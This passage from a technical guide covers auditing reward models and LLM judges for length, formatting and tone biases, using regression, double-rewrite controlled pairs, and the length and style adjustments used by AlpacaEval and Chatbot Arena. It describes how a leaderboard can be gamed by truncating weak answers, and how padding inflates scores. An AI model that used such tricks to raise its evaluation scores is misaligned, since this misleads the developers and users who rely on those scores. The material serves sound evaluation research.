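Spiliopoulou and colleagues added length to their equation for judges' ratings using the hyperbolic tangent, which levels off. An answer one standard deviation longer than average for its prompt gets a value of 0.76. At two standard deviations the value is 0.96, and a third adds only 0.03. This assumes that the length at which the effect levels off depends on the other answers to the same prompt. A reward model scores each response without seeing the others, so its length effect seems more likely to level off at a fixed number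 of tokens.

A spline joins several pieces at chosen points called knots. With straight pieces and one knot at 300 tokens, it fits the example exactly:

score = (tokens / 100) − (tokens above 300 / 100)

The slope is 1 below the knot and 1 − 1 = 0 above it. Two slopes are easy to follow, but the analyst has to know where to put the knot. Smooth splines with several knots are less sensitive to that choice, but a reader can't interpret their individual coefficients, so the analyst has to publish a graph instead of a number. Spiliopoulou and colleagues also tried smooth splines for the relationship between human and judge ratings, and their conclusions about which judges favoured their own answers did not change. When a curve doesn't change the conclusions, the analyst can report the straight line and mention the check.

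To model an interaction, the analyst adds the product of two features, or of a feature and a property of the prompt, to the regression. The prompt effects absorb the prompt type but not its product with list use. In the invented example, with conversation coded as 0 and how-to as 1, the list coefficient becomes −0.4 and the product's coefficient becomes 1.0. The −0.4 applies only to conversation, so a reader who sees it alone will wrongly conclude that lists lower the score for both types of prompt. Printing the effect for each type, −0.4 for conversation and 0.6 for how-to, is clearer. With 12 features there are 66 possible pairs, so the analyst should include only the interactions that the plots or prior knowledge suggest.

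When an analyst searches for a better equation, picking the terms and computing the standard errors on the same responses makes the standard errors too small. Choosing the terms on half of the prompts and estimating their coefficients on the other half avoids this.

### Fitting each type of prompt separately

Fitting a separate regression for each type of prompt, such as how-to questions, conversation or coding, lets every coefficient differ between types. Each regression is as easy to read as a single one for all prompts, but the reader has several sets of coefficients to compare. The estimates are also less precise. Splitting an audit set into four equal parts roughly doubles the standard errors.

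Separate fits also let the analyst choose how to weight each type when averaging the coefficients. Weighting the two types in the example equally gives 0.1. If 80% of a chatbot's real traffic is conversation, the relevant average is 0.2 × 0.6 − 0.8 × 0.4 = −0.20, so the pooled coefficient of 0.35 has the wrong sign for that chatbot's developer.

Spiliopoulou and colleagues refitted their equation for each type of task and each rated quality. Most judges favoured their own answers more on open-ended questions than on summaries. Overall, Llama 3 8B rated its own answers lower than the equation predicted, especially for faithfulness. A single coefficient would have hidden both patterns, but splitting the data doesn't explain them. The summarisation prompts came from older datasets, and the researchers suggest that some judges may have been trained on that data, so the difference between tasks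 may not be due to summarisation itself.

### Comparing with a flexible model

A flexible method such as gradient boosting, which combines many small decision trees, can find curves and interactions that the analyst hasn't specified. The analyst fits it to the same features and compares its predictions on new prompts with those of the linear equation. Much better predictions from the flexible model show that the linear form is losing information. The flexible model has no coefficients to publish, so it works best as a benchmark, with the linear equation still serving as the explanation.

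A linear model and a boosted model should differ only in form when they are compared. Chen and colleagues reported a 1.11-point gain from boosting, but part of it came from training on pairs instead of ratings. Compared with a linear model also trained on pairs, boosting gained 0.76 points (95% interval 0.43 to 1.10).

The linear equation's coefficients can be wrong even when the gap is this small. Both models used features of the response, the model that produced it and its position on the screen as inputs. Neither included prompt length, so boosting could not have found that the coefficient on response length rises with prompt length. Even with the right inputs, a flexible model would predict only slightly better by using an interaction that explains 3% of the variance.

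### Refitting on other responses

All the checks so far use responses from the same source, so the equation can pass a test on new prompts and still be wrong for responses from other sources. In the saturation example, new responses of 100 to 500 tokens would again give a slope of 0.5. The most direct test is to score responses from another chatbot, preferably one with a different style, and refit the equation. If the second chatbot writes responses of 400 to 800 tokens, the slope drops to 0. The original equation correctly predicts the scores of that chatbot's shortest responses but gives scores 2 points too high for its longest ones.

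When the coefficients differ, the analyst can look for the reason by reweighting one set of responses so that its lengths match the other's. Buja and colleagues prove that weights based only on the features leave a correctly specified coefficient unchanged. If the two length coefficients agree after reweighting, the different range of lengths probably caused the gap. If they still differ, the likely causes are an interaction with something else that differs between the sets, or a missing feature, such as substance, that correlates more strongly with length in one chatbot's writing than in the other's. This check complicates the report, because the analyst has to include a second set of coefficients and say which responses each set describes.

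A curved equation needs this test as much as a straight one. Lamparth and colleagues applied a published correction to five reward models. The correction estimates a smooth curve of reward against length and removes it. On AlpacaEval's general instructions, it cut the average size of the correlation between reward and length from 0.316 to 0.037 when they pooled all the responses. But among responses to the same prompt, it left four of the five models with a negative correlation, and for three of those the correlation was larger in size than before. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, all five ended up with a positive correlation.

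## Checking the regression against controlled pairs

A grader can score any text, so an analyst can test a feature's effect by experiment. The analyst rewrites a response to change one feature, scores both versions, and averages the difference over many responses. Both versions answer the same prompt and, if the rewriting goes well, have the same substance. Features the analyst forgot to measure are then the same in both versions and can't bias the result. But rewriting usually changes more than one thing, so controlled pairs can give biased results too.

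### Rewriting once and rewriting twice

A program can make some edits, such as removing Markdown symbols, but making a response longer or more positive requires a language model. In *RATE*, Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2025) developed a method for correcting the errors that a language model makes when it rewrites a response. They consider features that a response either has or lacks, and compare three ways of estimating a feature's effect on the reward.

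The naive estimate is the mean reward of the responses with the feature minus the mean reward of those without it. It involves no rewriting and doesn't adjust for other differences between the two groups. If negative film reviews contain more typos than positive ones, the naive estimate for sentiment will include the effect of the typos.

In the single-rewrite estimate, GPT-4o rewrites each response to add or remove the feature, with instructions to change nothing else, and the analyst compares the rewrite's reward with the original's. But GPT-4o also tidies the text. In one of the paper's examples, a badly misspelt review that began with "It" had a reward of −7.6. GPT-4o rewrote it to start with a consonant but also corrected the spelling, and the reward rose to −5.6. Starting with a vowel therefore appears to lower the reward by two points, although the typos almost certainly explain the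 whole difference.

Reber and colleagues therefore have GPT-4o rewrite the response a second time to restore the feature's original state. In the example, the third version starts with "It" again but keeps the correct spelling, and its reward is also −5.6. GPT-4o rewrote both the second and third versions, so comparing their rewards gives the right answer of zero.

The algebra is short. Write r for the reward of an original without the feature, τ for the effect of the feature, and e for the effect of the tidying:

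| Version | Feature | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Original | no | r |
| Rewrite | yes | r + τ + e |
| Rewrite of the rewrite | no | r + e |

When the original lacks the feature, the rewrite's score minus the original's is τ + e, and the rewrite's score minus the score of its own rewrite is τ. When the original has the feature, the original's score minus the rewrite's is τ − e. Even with a single rewrite, these errors would cancel if the audit set contained equal numbers of both kinds of original and tidying helped both equally. They don't cancel if only the reviews that start with a vowel contain typos.

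The difference can be large in ordinary text too. Reber and colleagues print eight randomly chosen answers from ELI5, a collection of explanations by Reddit users, with their rewards at each stage of rewriting for length. The single-rewrite estimates average 0.019 and the double-rewrite estimates 0.002. Eight answers are too few to measure the effect of length, but they illustrate the difference. One short answer, written without capital letters, gained 0.038 when GPT-4o made it longer and lost only 0.007 when GPT-4o shortened it again. Most of the gain came from something other than length, probably better prose.

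The method gives separate estimates for adding the feature to responses that lack it and removing it from responses that have it. The overall estimate averages the two, weighted by the number of responses of each kind. The two estimates can differ even when both are correct. If a grader stops rewarding length at 300 tokens, lengthening a 200-token answer raises its score, while cutting a 500-token answer to 400 leaves its score unchanged. An analyst who wants to know how training will change a chatbot that writes short answers needs the estimate for adding length.

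### Two assumptions

Reber and colleagues prove that the double-rewrite estimate is right on average under two assumptions.

The first assumption is that the side effects of a rewrite do not depend on its direction. For example, GPT-4o must be as likely to fix typos when it makes a review positive as when it makes one negative. The assumption fails if the rewriter adds lists whenever it lengthens a response and removes them whenever it shortens one. The two versions then differ in both length and lists, no matter how many times each is rewritten.

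This assumption also rules out side effects that build up. A rewriter can correct a typo only once, but it might add more lists on every pass. In the running example, suppose each pass adds half a standard deviation of lists, which raises the score by 0.05. For a short original, the lengthened version scores 0.25 above the original (0.20 from length and 0.05 from lists), and the shortened-again version scores 0.10 above it after two passes, so the estimate is 0.15. For a long original, the same reasoning gives 0.25. The average is the correct 0.20 only if half the originals are short.

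The second assumption is that the effects of the side changes and of the feature are additive. This fails if, for example, a grader rewards extra length in a well-written answer but not in a sloppy one. GPT-4o wrote both versions in the comparison, so both are well written, and the estimate describes the effect of length in well-written text. It would be too high for sloppy originals.

A feature can also be impossible to change on its own. Reber and colleagues had GPT-4o reverse the sentiment of chatbot answers, and it turned a list of what a criminal justice degree enables people to do into a list of what the degree doesn't enable them to do. The reward fell from 0.107 to 0.039, then rose to 0.109 when GPT-4o reversed the sentiment again. The reward could equally have fallen because the answer became negative or because it became false. Rewriting twice can't separate these explanations,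 because the answer becomes false every time it becomes negative. The researchers also found that neutral text has no clear sentiment to reverse. For example, GPT-4o rewrote a question about folding clothes to ask whether the user wanted them "frustratingly square".

*BiasReducer* (2026) handles changes common to all rewriting differently, by pooling edits that increase an attribute with edits that decrease it and learning a separate measure of what the two kinds of edit have in common. This also works best when the side effects are the same in both directions.

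### Tests with a known answer

Reber and colleagues tested the method in cases where they knew roughly what the answer should be. They added typos only to IMDB film reviews that started with a vowel, and gradually increased the share of words with typos. The first letter of a review should not affect its reward, so the true effect of starting with a vowel should stay near zero. The naive and single-rewrite estimates became more negative as the typos increased, while the double-rewrite estimate stayed near zero.

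In another test, the researchers used a sentiment classifier as the grader. It scores how positive a text is, so length should have little effect on the score. They selected reviews so that length and positive sentiment became steadily more correlated. At first, half the reviews of each sentiment were long. By the end, all the positive reviews were long and all the negative ones were short. As the correlation increased, the naive estimate of the effect of length rose sharply. Both rewriting estimates stayed close to zero, although the single-rewrite estimate drifted downwards.

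If the regression had included typos, its coefficient for starting with a vowel would also have been near zero. But the analyst would have had to think of typos, whereas the double rewrite works without a list of confounders. When every long review is positive and every short one negative, a regression can't separate length from sentiment. Rewriting creates the missing combinations, such as short positive reviews.

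In a third test, Reber and colleagues used helpfulness, a feature that should have a real effect. They estimated how much the reward model ArmoRM rewards helpfulness as they increased its correlation with complexity in the sample. The naive estimate grew with the correlation, while the rewriting estimates stayed positive and nearly constant, as they should if the reward model has not changed.

### Results on real reward models

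The researchers applied the naive and double-rewrite estimates to several leading open reward models. The naive estimates were much larger than the double-rewrite ones for length, complexity and helpfulness, and smaller for sentiment. The researchers suggest that the well-known length bias of reward models may be mainly an artefact of naive evaluation. They also compared a reward model called FsfairX with one that the company NCSOFT had designed to correct several of FsfairX's suspected biases, including length. Judging by the double-rewrite estimates, NCSOFT's model improved less on length than the naive estimates indicated, and may have started to penalise complexity.

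These results are strong evidence against comparing raw averages, but much weaker evidence about regression. The naive estimate has no controls and pools responses to different prompts, so it includes prompt effects as well as confounding. The running example shows how much a naive estimate and a regression can differ. If lengths follow a bell curve and the analyst calls every response of above-average length "long", long responses are on average 1.6 standard deviations longer than short ones.

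| Estimate | Difference in score between long and short |
|---|---|
| Naive | 0.88 |
| Regression on length and lists | 0.77 |
| Regression on length, lists and substance | 0.32 |
| Changing length alone by the same amount | 0.32 |

A double rewrite that changed only length would also give 0.32. That is far below the naive 0.88, but the gap doesn't show whether a particular regression is any good, because the regression that omits substance is nearly as wrong as the naive estimate, while the one that includes it is exactly right.

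An auditor needs a study that fits a regression with controls and measures controlled pairs on the same grader, but none appears to have been published. The closest analogue concerns features inside a language model instead of features of text. *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (2026) compares the estimated effect of changing an internal feature with how well that feature predicts the probability of the model's answer. For the features its method selected, the effect of the change was only a few percent of the regression coefficient. Elsewhere in the analysis, the two differed in sign. Omitted variables accounted for a substantial part of the gap. The outcome was not a reward, so the size of the gap may differ for reward scores, but the result is a reason to check a regression against controlled pairs.

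### Comparing people and models on the same pairs

Controlled pairs can also show whether a grader's preferences match people's. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) used the double-rewrite method to make 100 pairs for each of five features: length, structure (such as lists), jargon, flattery and vagueness. Four reward models scored both versions, and three people judged each pair.

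For each rewritten pair, the researchers measured how much more of the feature one version had than the other, then correlated this difference across pairs with which version the grader chose. Averaged over the five features, the correlation was +0.36 for reward models and −0.12 for people, so on average reward models leaned towards these features and people leaned slightly away from them. If the versions came in random order and always differed by the same amount, these correlations would mean that reward models chose the version with more of the feature 68% of the time and people chose it 44% of the time.

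The third figure, 65.5%, is how often annotators chose the structured response when only one of the two was structured. It comes from 2,500 ordinary pairs in the data used to train the reward models, not from rewritten pairs or from reward models. This is a naive estimate because structured responses may also have been more accurate or complete, so it doesn't show that annotators liked the structure itself.

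In the rewritten pairs, the reward models chose the more structured version 89.5% of the time, and people chose it about as often. An average over five features hides this agreement. The reward models and people disagreed much more about length and jargon. The reward models chose the longer version 60.1% of the time, while people chose it 33.7% of the time. For jargon, the figures were 47.5% and 20.9%.

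These percentages show how often a version wins, not by how much. If a reward model always scores the longer version 0.01 points higher, that version wins 100% of pairs, even though length hardly affects the scores. To check a regression coefficient, the analyst needs the average difference in reward between the two versions.

The human figures for length are also less certain than they look, because the paper's agreement rates imply that all three people chose the same version in only 14 of the 89 length pairs with a clear majority. Noise in these judgements weakens the human correlation. It also raises the rate at which models appear to disagree with people (39.4% on average across the five features), because even a perfect model of human taste could not predict the noise.

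The pairs did not always differ only in the feature being tested. In the paper's example of a length pair, the short version lists better heart health, stronger muscles and less stress as benefits of exercise. The long version adds jogging, 30 minutes a day and cortisol levels, and uses the stilted phrase "muscular fortification" for stronger muscles, so it also has more detail and more jargon. For structure, the appendix gives an instruction to remove flattery instead of one to remove lists. This is probably a copying error, since reward models would hardly have had such a strong preference if both versions were structured.

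### What else changes when a response gets longer

A pair designed to isolate one feature can still give the wrong answer. In the running example, lengthening a response by one standard deviation and changing nothing else raises the score by 0.20. If the rewriter also adds half a standard deviation of lists, the score rises by 0.25. If the added length is padding that lowers substance by 0.2 standard deviations, for example by burying a key point, the score rises by only 0.20 − 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.08. If the rewriter adds lists and substance in the proportions found in the audit set, half a standard deviation of each, the score rises by 0.55. All four results come from the same grader, but they would seem to contradict each other if an analyst called each one "the effect of length".

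In real text, it is hard to change one feature without changing others. Extra words either add content or dilute what is already there, so making a response longer always changes something else too. *Revealing Side Effects of Using Style Features on Conversational Agents* (2026) tested 12 style features and similarly found that prompting or steering a chatbot towards one feature also changed others, including politeness, engagement and length.

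One way to separate length from substance is to make some pairs in which the longer answer has more substance and others in which it doesn't. *Judging the Judges* (Soumik, 2026) did this with five judges. For 50 expansion pairs, a language model lengthened an answer to about 2.8 times its original length, adding elaboration but no new facts. For 25 truncation pairs, a program cut a full answer to about 40% of its length at a sentence boundary, so the longer version was more complete.

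The score for the expansion pairs was the share of pairs in which the judge chose the longer version minus the share in which it chose the shorter one:

| Judge | Preference for the expanded version |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.12 |
| GPT-4o | −0.04 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.24 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.40 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.44 |

In the truncation pairs, all five judges chose the complete version 88% to 100% of the time. Truncation alone can't reveal a length bias, because a judge that favors length and a judge that favors completeness will both choose the longer version. The expansion pairs distinguish the two because their extra words add nothing. In these pairs, Llama and Gemini Pro preferred the longer answers, while GPT-4o and Claude did not. With 50 pairs, the standard error of each score could be as large as 0.14, so Claude's apparent preference for shorter answers may be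 due to chance. The language model's padding may also have been worse than a person's, in which case the scores understate the judges' preference for length.

Soumik also reports that an earlier analysis counted choices of the first response instead of choices of the longer one. The longer version came first in 34 of the 50 pairs, and the error inflated the measured length bias. This mistake is easy to make, so an analyst who uses a judge should record which response in each pair is the longer version.

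Formatting is easier to change on its own than length, since a program can remove Markdown without changing the words. Soumik's formatting pairs compared Markdown with plain prose with the same content. Four of the five judges strongly preferred Markdown, with scores from +0.40 to +0.76, and the fifth, GPT-4o, scored +0.10. On a sample of 30 of these pairs, two people chose the Markdown version 57% of the time, while those four judges chose it 73% to 97% of the time.

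Some researchers vary length by changing the chatbot's instructions, which falls between observing natural responses and editing finished ones. In *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models*, Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026) asked two chatbots for concise, default or detailed answers to 406 clinical cases. DeepSeek-V4-Pro's median answer grew from about 506 characters to 1,905. An automated grader checked each answer against a list of points written by doctors. On average, the score rose by 0.058 for every 1,000 extra characters, on a scale where 1 means full marks.

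Each case appeared with all three instructions, so differences between cases can't explain the result. But a chatbot asked for detail writes about more things, and a longer answer is more likely to cover the listed points, so Zhao and colleagues say that the slope combines the effects of length and content. It is a good estimate of the effect of asking for more detail but a poor estimate of the effect of padding. In the running example, it would be closer to 0.55 than to 0.20.

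### Why the two methods can disagree

If the regression gives 0.48 for length and the controlled pairs give 0.20, confounding is the obvious explanation to test first. The analyst can measure the likeliest missing feature, even if only for a sample of prompts, and add it to the regression. In the running example, adding substance makes the two estimates agree. If the length coefficient barely changes and the new feature is measured well, something else explains the difference.

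The two methods may also disagree because they describe different populations of responses. For the invented grader that rewards lists in how-to answers and penalises them in conversation, the regression gave 0.35, but pairs made from equal numbers of both kinds would give 0.1. This gap comes from the mix of responses, not from an error in either method or a missing feature. To check for this, the analyst calculates the pair result separately for each type of prompt, then averages the results using the regression's weights. Here, counting how-to answers three times as much as conversation brings the pair result to 0.35 as well. When the originals come from a different source than the audit set, the analyst should also refit the regression on responses from that source.

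Another possibility is that "longer" means something different in natural responses than in the pairs. The extra words in natural responses may be further points, fuller explanations, repetition or polite remarks, while those in the pairs depend on how the rewriter interpreted the instruction. The analyst can make several longer versions of each response, one with more points, one with more explanation of the same points and one with filler, and compare the score changes. The analyst can also read a sample of natural pairs and note what the longer response adds. If it mostly adds new points, the filler pairs are the wrong comparison for the length coefficient, though they may still be the right one for predicting how much a chatbot can raise its score by padding.

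Finally, the rewriting may change more than the intended feature. The analyst should measure every feature in both versions, as in the original audit, and have people check a sample for changes in substance. The analyst can also test a placebo rewrite, in which the rewriter rewords the response but keeps its length, lists and content the same, much as Revel and colleagues had a model reword responses in their rewriting test. If the average score changes, something about the rewriter's style affects the grader. Repeating the experiment with a different rewriter shows whether the result depends on which model does the rewriting.

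Several of these explanations can apply at once. In the training data that Bharadwaj and colleagues examined, when only one response contained jargon, annotators chose it 54.4% of the time. In the rewritten pairs, people chose the version with more jargon only 20.9% of the time. Confounding may explain the difference, if jargon in natural responses tends to come with expertise. But different people judged the two sets, and they were asked different questions. The rewritten versions were also produced under an instruction to address a technically proficient audience, so they may contain jargon that a sensible writer would not have used. Bharadwaj and colleagues suggest that isolating a feature also makes it more noticeable. The tests above are needed to determine how much each explanation contributes.

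### Combining the two methods

A regression can cover dozens of features without any new text, while controlled pairs require a separate set of rewrites for each feature. Reber and colleagues spent only about $60 on rewriting 25,000 film reviews twice, so most of the work is usually in checking the rewrites. It makes sense to screen features with the regression and test the most important ones with pairs.

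The regression shows which features have large coefficients, and whether the effects seem to level off or depend on the type of prompt. The analyst should then choose which features to test by how much a mistake about them would matter. This includes features with small coefficients if the analyst suspects a larger effect. For example, the regression can hide a positive effect of length if long answers in the audit set also tend to have some unmeasured fault.

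For each chosen feature, the analyst draws responses at random from prompts that the regression did not use. The rewriter should both increase and decrease the feature, by small and large amounts, and then rewrite each result to reverse the change. The analyst scores both rewritten versions and measures all their features. Detecting a large gap does not take many pairs. If the score changes for a one-unit change in length have a standard deviation of 0.4, 100 pairs give a standard error of 0.04, which is small enough to distinguish an average change of 0.20 from one of 0.48.

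The last step is to test whether the coefficients predict the score changes in the pairs. The predicted change for a pair is the sum, over all features, of each feature's coefficient times the change in that feature. The table shows what two equations predict for the four rewrites of the running example, each of which adds one standard deviation of length.

| What else changes | Actual change in score | Predicted from length and lists | Predicted with substance too |
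|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.20 | 0.48 | 0.20 |
| Lists rise by 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.55 | 0.25 |
| Substance falls by 0.2 | 0.08 | 0.48 | 0.08 |
| Lists and substance rise by 0.5 | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.55 |

The equation that includes substance predicts every rewrite correctly, even those with side effects, so a pair with side effects is useful if the analyst has measured what changed. The equation without substance is right only in the last row, where the rewriter adds substance along with length, as the original writers did. An analyst who tested this equation only on responses written to the instruction "give more detail" could conclude that it was sound, and then badly mispredict the effect of padding.

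With many pairs, the analyst can regress the actual score changes on the predicted ones. If the coefficients are right, the slope will be close to 1 and the constant close to 0. For the equation that omits substance, pairs that change only length give a slope of 0.20 / 0.48 = 0.42, so its length coefficient is more than twice the effect of length alone. A constant well above zero means one version scores higher for reasons unrelated to the measured changes, which suggests a side effect of rewriting. The analyst should run this test separately for each feature, because a coefficient too high for length and one too low for hedging can produce a slope near 1 when the pairs are pooled.

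Once the two sources agree, the analyst can add the pairs to the audit set and fit one regression to all the data. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2025) proves, for a simplified kind of reward, that features are less correlated in pairs made by changing one randomly chosen attribute than in pairs sampled from ordinary preference data, which makes their effects easier for a regression to separate. Pooling the sources before they agree would be a mistake, because the combined coefficient would mix estimates of two different quantities.

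A screening result that predicts well can still fail the test with pairs. In *RewardExplainer*, He, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained language models to name the behaviour that made a reward model prefer one of two responses. They tested each explanation by adding the behaviour to the lower-scoring response, which should raise its reward, and removing it from the higher-scoring one, which should lower its reward. Even after the explainers were trained on the results of such tests, their explanations passed in both directions only 38% to 48% of the time, depending on the explainer and the reward model. Explanations from the explainer with the 48% pass rate correctly predicted the reward model's original preference 92% of the time. Poor rewriting may account for some of the failures, but a behaviour can also distinguish the higher-scoring response without being the reason for its score, as length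 can in a regression that leaves out substance.

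## Using the regression to adjust scores

An analyst who finds a length bias by regression can use the fitted coefficient to remove it. If each additional unit of length is associated with a 0.48 increase in score, the analyst can subtract 0.48 times each response's length from its score and use the result. Leaderboards adjust their chatbot rankings this way, and some developers adjust their training rewards.

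### Two ways to remove a feature

For rewards and ratings, the analyst subtracts the feature's fitted contribution from each score:

adjusted score = score − (coefficient × feature)

When the data are choices between two responses, there is no score to subtract from, so the analyst fits the logistic equation, sets the length difference to zero and predicts how often each chatbot would win. This follows the same logic as subtraction. If a linear equation has a constant for each chatbot, both methods give a chatbot the same average score, because its remainders average to zero.

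In the running example, the equation that omits substance has a length coefficient of 0.48, while the true effect is 0.20. Subtracting 0.48 L from the true equation gives:

adjusted score = −0.28 L + 0.1 B + 0.6 Q + noise

The grader used to reward padding, and the adjusted score penalises length by more than the grader rewarded it. Suppose one response is average on every feature, and another has the same lists but is one standard deviation longer and has 0.4 standard deviations more substance.

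| Adjustment | Lead of the longer response |
|---|---|
| None | 0.44 |
| Subtract 0.20 L | 0.24 |
| Subtract 0.48 L | −0.04 |

After the larger subtraction, the more complete answer scores lower. A response that is one standard deviation longer needs 0.28 / 0.6 = 0.47 standard deviations more substance to break even. Such a response has that much more substance on average in this audit set, so the omitted-variable bias carries over into the adjusted scores and removes all the credit that long responses typically earn for their content.

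Refitting the regression won't reveal the mistake. If the analyst regresses the adjusted scores on length and lists, the length coefficient is zero because the subtraction removed exactly the length effect that the first regression estimated.

The right amount to subtract is 0.20 L, and the analyst can estimate this coefficient by measuring substance or by making controlled pairs that differ only in length. Even this adjustment lowers the score's correlation with substance from 0.73 to 0.70, because the longer responses here tend to have more substance. Subtracting 0.48 L lowers it to 0.58. The unadjusted score is therefore the best guide to substance when nobody is padding responses, but the analyst has reason to adjust because somebody will pad them to raise the score.

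### Length-controlled AlpacaEval

The best-known adjustment of this kind is for AlpacaEval, a leaderboard on which chatbots answer 805 instructions. A judge based on GPT-4 Turbo compares each answer with one from a baseline model, also GPT-4 Turbo, and gives the probability that the chatbot's answer is better. The average probability is the chatbot's win rate. Developers could raise it just by making their chatbots wordier. Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, therefore estimated what the win rate would be if a chatbot's answers were as long as the baseline's. Their logistic equation has three terms:

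log [P(chatbot wins) / P(baseline wins)] = (θ_m − θ_b) + φ × tanh(length difference / its standard deviation) + (ψ_m − ψ_b) × γ

The first term compares the strength of the chatbot, m, with that of the baseline, b. The second is the effect of length, which has a separate φ for each chatbot and levels off because of a hyperbolic tangent. In the last term, γ measures how difficult the instruction is for the baseline, and the ψ's allow difficulty to affect the two models differently. The researchers estimated γ once, using all the chatbots, and fitted the other terms for each chatbot separately. Adding a chatbot therefore doesn't change the scores of the others.

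The adjusted win rate is the average of the predicted probabilities over the instructions, with the length term dropped. Suppose a chatbot's strength term is −0.4, its φ is 0.8, the instruction term is zero, and its answer is one standard deviation longer than the baseline's. The log odds are −0.4 + 0.8 × 0.76 = 0.21, which is a 55% chance of winning. Without the length term, the chance is 40%. The result still behaves like a win rate, since the baseline scores 50% against itself and swapping the two models turns 40% into 60%.

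Dubois and colleagues treat length as a mediator and want to measure only the part of the chatbot's advantage that does not pass through it. This requires that nothing outside the equation affects both the length of an answer and the verdict, but substance probably affects both. The strength term accounts for a chatbot's average substance, but some of its answers are longer because they cover more, and φ will include the judge's reward for the extra coverage.

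The adjustment made the leaderboard much harder to game with verbosity. When the baseline model was told to be concise or to give as much detail as possible, its win rate ranged from 22.9% to 64.3% before adjustment and from 41.9% to 51.6% after. Claude 2.1's adjusted win rate still rose with verbosity, from 18.2% to 30.3%, compared with 9.2% to 24.4% before adjustment. Some of this gain may be deserved, since a chatbot told to be concise may leave out useful content.

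Across 38 chatbots, the rank correlation with Chatbot Arena, where people vote, rose from 0.94 to 0.98 (p = 0.07 for the improvement). Voters there also favour long answers, so the closer match means that the leaderboard's preference for length moved closer to theirs, not that it disappeared.

Dubois and colleagues also tested two simpler adjustments. A length-balanced win rate averages the results for answers longer than the baseline's with the results for shorter ones. A length-normalised win rate divides the win rate by a function of the average length difference.

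| Method | Correlation with Chatbot Arena | Relative spread across concise, standard and verbose prompts | Points gained by truncation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unadjusted | 0.94 | 26% | 0 |
| Length-controlled | 0.98 | 10% | 8.5 |
| Length-normalised | 0.96 | 15% | 3.6 |
| Length-balanced | 0.95 | 15% | 40.8 |

The last column shows a weakness that the adjustments create. Someone can game the adjusted score by keeping a chatbot's best answers, provided they are about as long as the baseline's, and cutting all the others to a few characters. The chatbot then loses whenever its answer is short, so the regression attributes the losses to length and predicts a high win rate at equal length. In a test on GPT-4's answers, this method produced an unadjusted win rate of 3.7% and a length-controlled win rate of 25.9%. It deliberately creates omitted-variable bias, because cutting an answer removes its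 substance as well as its length.

To limit the damage, Dubois and colleagues added a penalty for large values of φ to the fitting procedure. The regression then attributes losses to the chatbot's strength first and only what remains to length. This reduced the cheat's win rate to 12.2%, still more than three times the unadjusted figure, and had almost no effect on honest chatbots.

### Adjusting people's votes

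Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang, in *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, applied the same idea to votes by people. Chatbot Arena ranks chatbots with the Bradley-Terry formula, which gives each one a strength. The researchers added four style features:

log [P(A wins) / P(B wins)] = strength of A − strength of B + (coefficients × style differences)

The features are length in tokens and the numbers of Markdown headers, lists and bold elements. Each length difference is divided by the two answers' combined length. A 20-token difference is therefore 0.33 for answers of 20 and 40 tokens, but only 0.02 for answers of 500 and 520.

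Length mattered far more than formatting. With style held equal, GPT-4o-mini and Grok-2-mini fell below most of the leading models, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B rose.

Li and colleagues warn that length may correlate with real quality. They give the example of a reasoning question, where explaining each step makes an answer both longer and better. The adjusted ranking would then give too little credit to chatbots that explain their reasoning. They hoped to run randomised trials to separate the effects of length and quality.

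In 2025, Arena, the organisation that runs the leaderboard, extended the method to emojis and tone. Gemini 2.0 Flash labelled the tone of each chatbot's responses on a five-step scale from very negative to very positive. Cheerful chatbots such as Grok 3 fell in the adjusted ranking, and the more restrained Claude 3.7 rose. Very positive responses beat neutral ones 64% of the time. But very negative responses also beat neutral ones, 54% of the time, probably because some users had asked the chatbot to make fun of them. A regression with one coefficient per tone makes the same adjustment for requested and unrequested insults, so it may remove credit for following instructions.

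Arena still uses style control in its ratings, according to its website. LMArena's open-source ranking software, *Arena-Rank*, includes the style-controlled leaderboard as an example.

A rival leaderboard, Showdown, adjusts for how long each response took to load, as well as for the number of tokens and Markdown elements. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025), which is unrelated to the SEAL study of reward models, describes the equation as of September 2025. Before any adjustment, a response 2,000 tokens longer than the other response won 67% of the time, and one 2,000 tokens shorter won 20% of the time.

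People preferred responses that loaded more slowly. Scale AI suggests that users may associate a wait with careful thought, but acknowledges that unmeasured factors could explain the pattern. One such factor may be reasoning time, since models that reason for longer before answering are slower and sometimes better. Adjusting for loading time alone moved Claude Opus 4.1 with extended thinking from 2nd place to 7th. If the extra thinking improved its answers, the adjustment partly penalized it for giving better ones.

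Adjusting people's votes also needs a different justification from adjusting a judge's verdicts. If people like headings because headings make an answer easier to read, the preference isn't a mistake. The adjusted ranking shows which chatbot people would choose if the answers looked alike. A reader picking a chatbot to use may reasonably care more about the unadjusted ranking, which shows which one people choose now.

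### Training against an adjusted reward

On a leaderboard, the adjustment applies to the scores of responses that already exist. In training, the adjusted reward determines which responses the chatbot writes next, and these may differ from the ones in the audit set.

A simplified model of training shows what can go wrong. Developers usually train a chatbot to maximise reward minus a penalty, of strength β, for moving away from the starting chatbot. Suppose the features of the starting chatbot's responses follow bell curves. If the developer subtracts k × L from the reward, the average of any other feature after training changes by:

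−k × (covariance of length with that feature) / β

With β = 1 and a starting chatbot whose responses have the same correlations as the running example, training has these effects, in standard deviations:

| Reward | Change in length | Change in substance |
|---|---|---|
| Unadjusted | +0.55 | +0.73 |
| 0.20 L subtracted | +0.35 | +0.63 |
| 0.48 L subtracted | +0.07 | +0.49 |

Subtracting 0.48 L almost stops the responses from getting longer, but it also removes a third of the improvement in substance. If length and substance instead had a correlation of −0.5 in the chatbot's responses, perhaps because it rambles when it doesn't know the answer, the same subtraction would increase substance by 0.24. The outcome depends on how the chatbot being trained writes, but the audit set may consist of other chatbots' responses.

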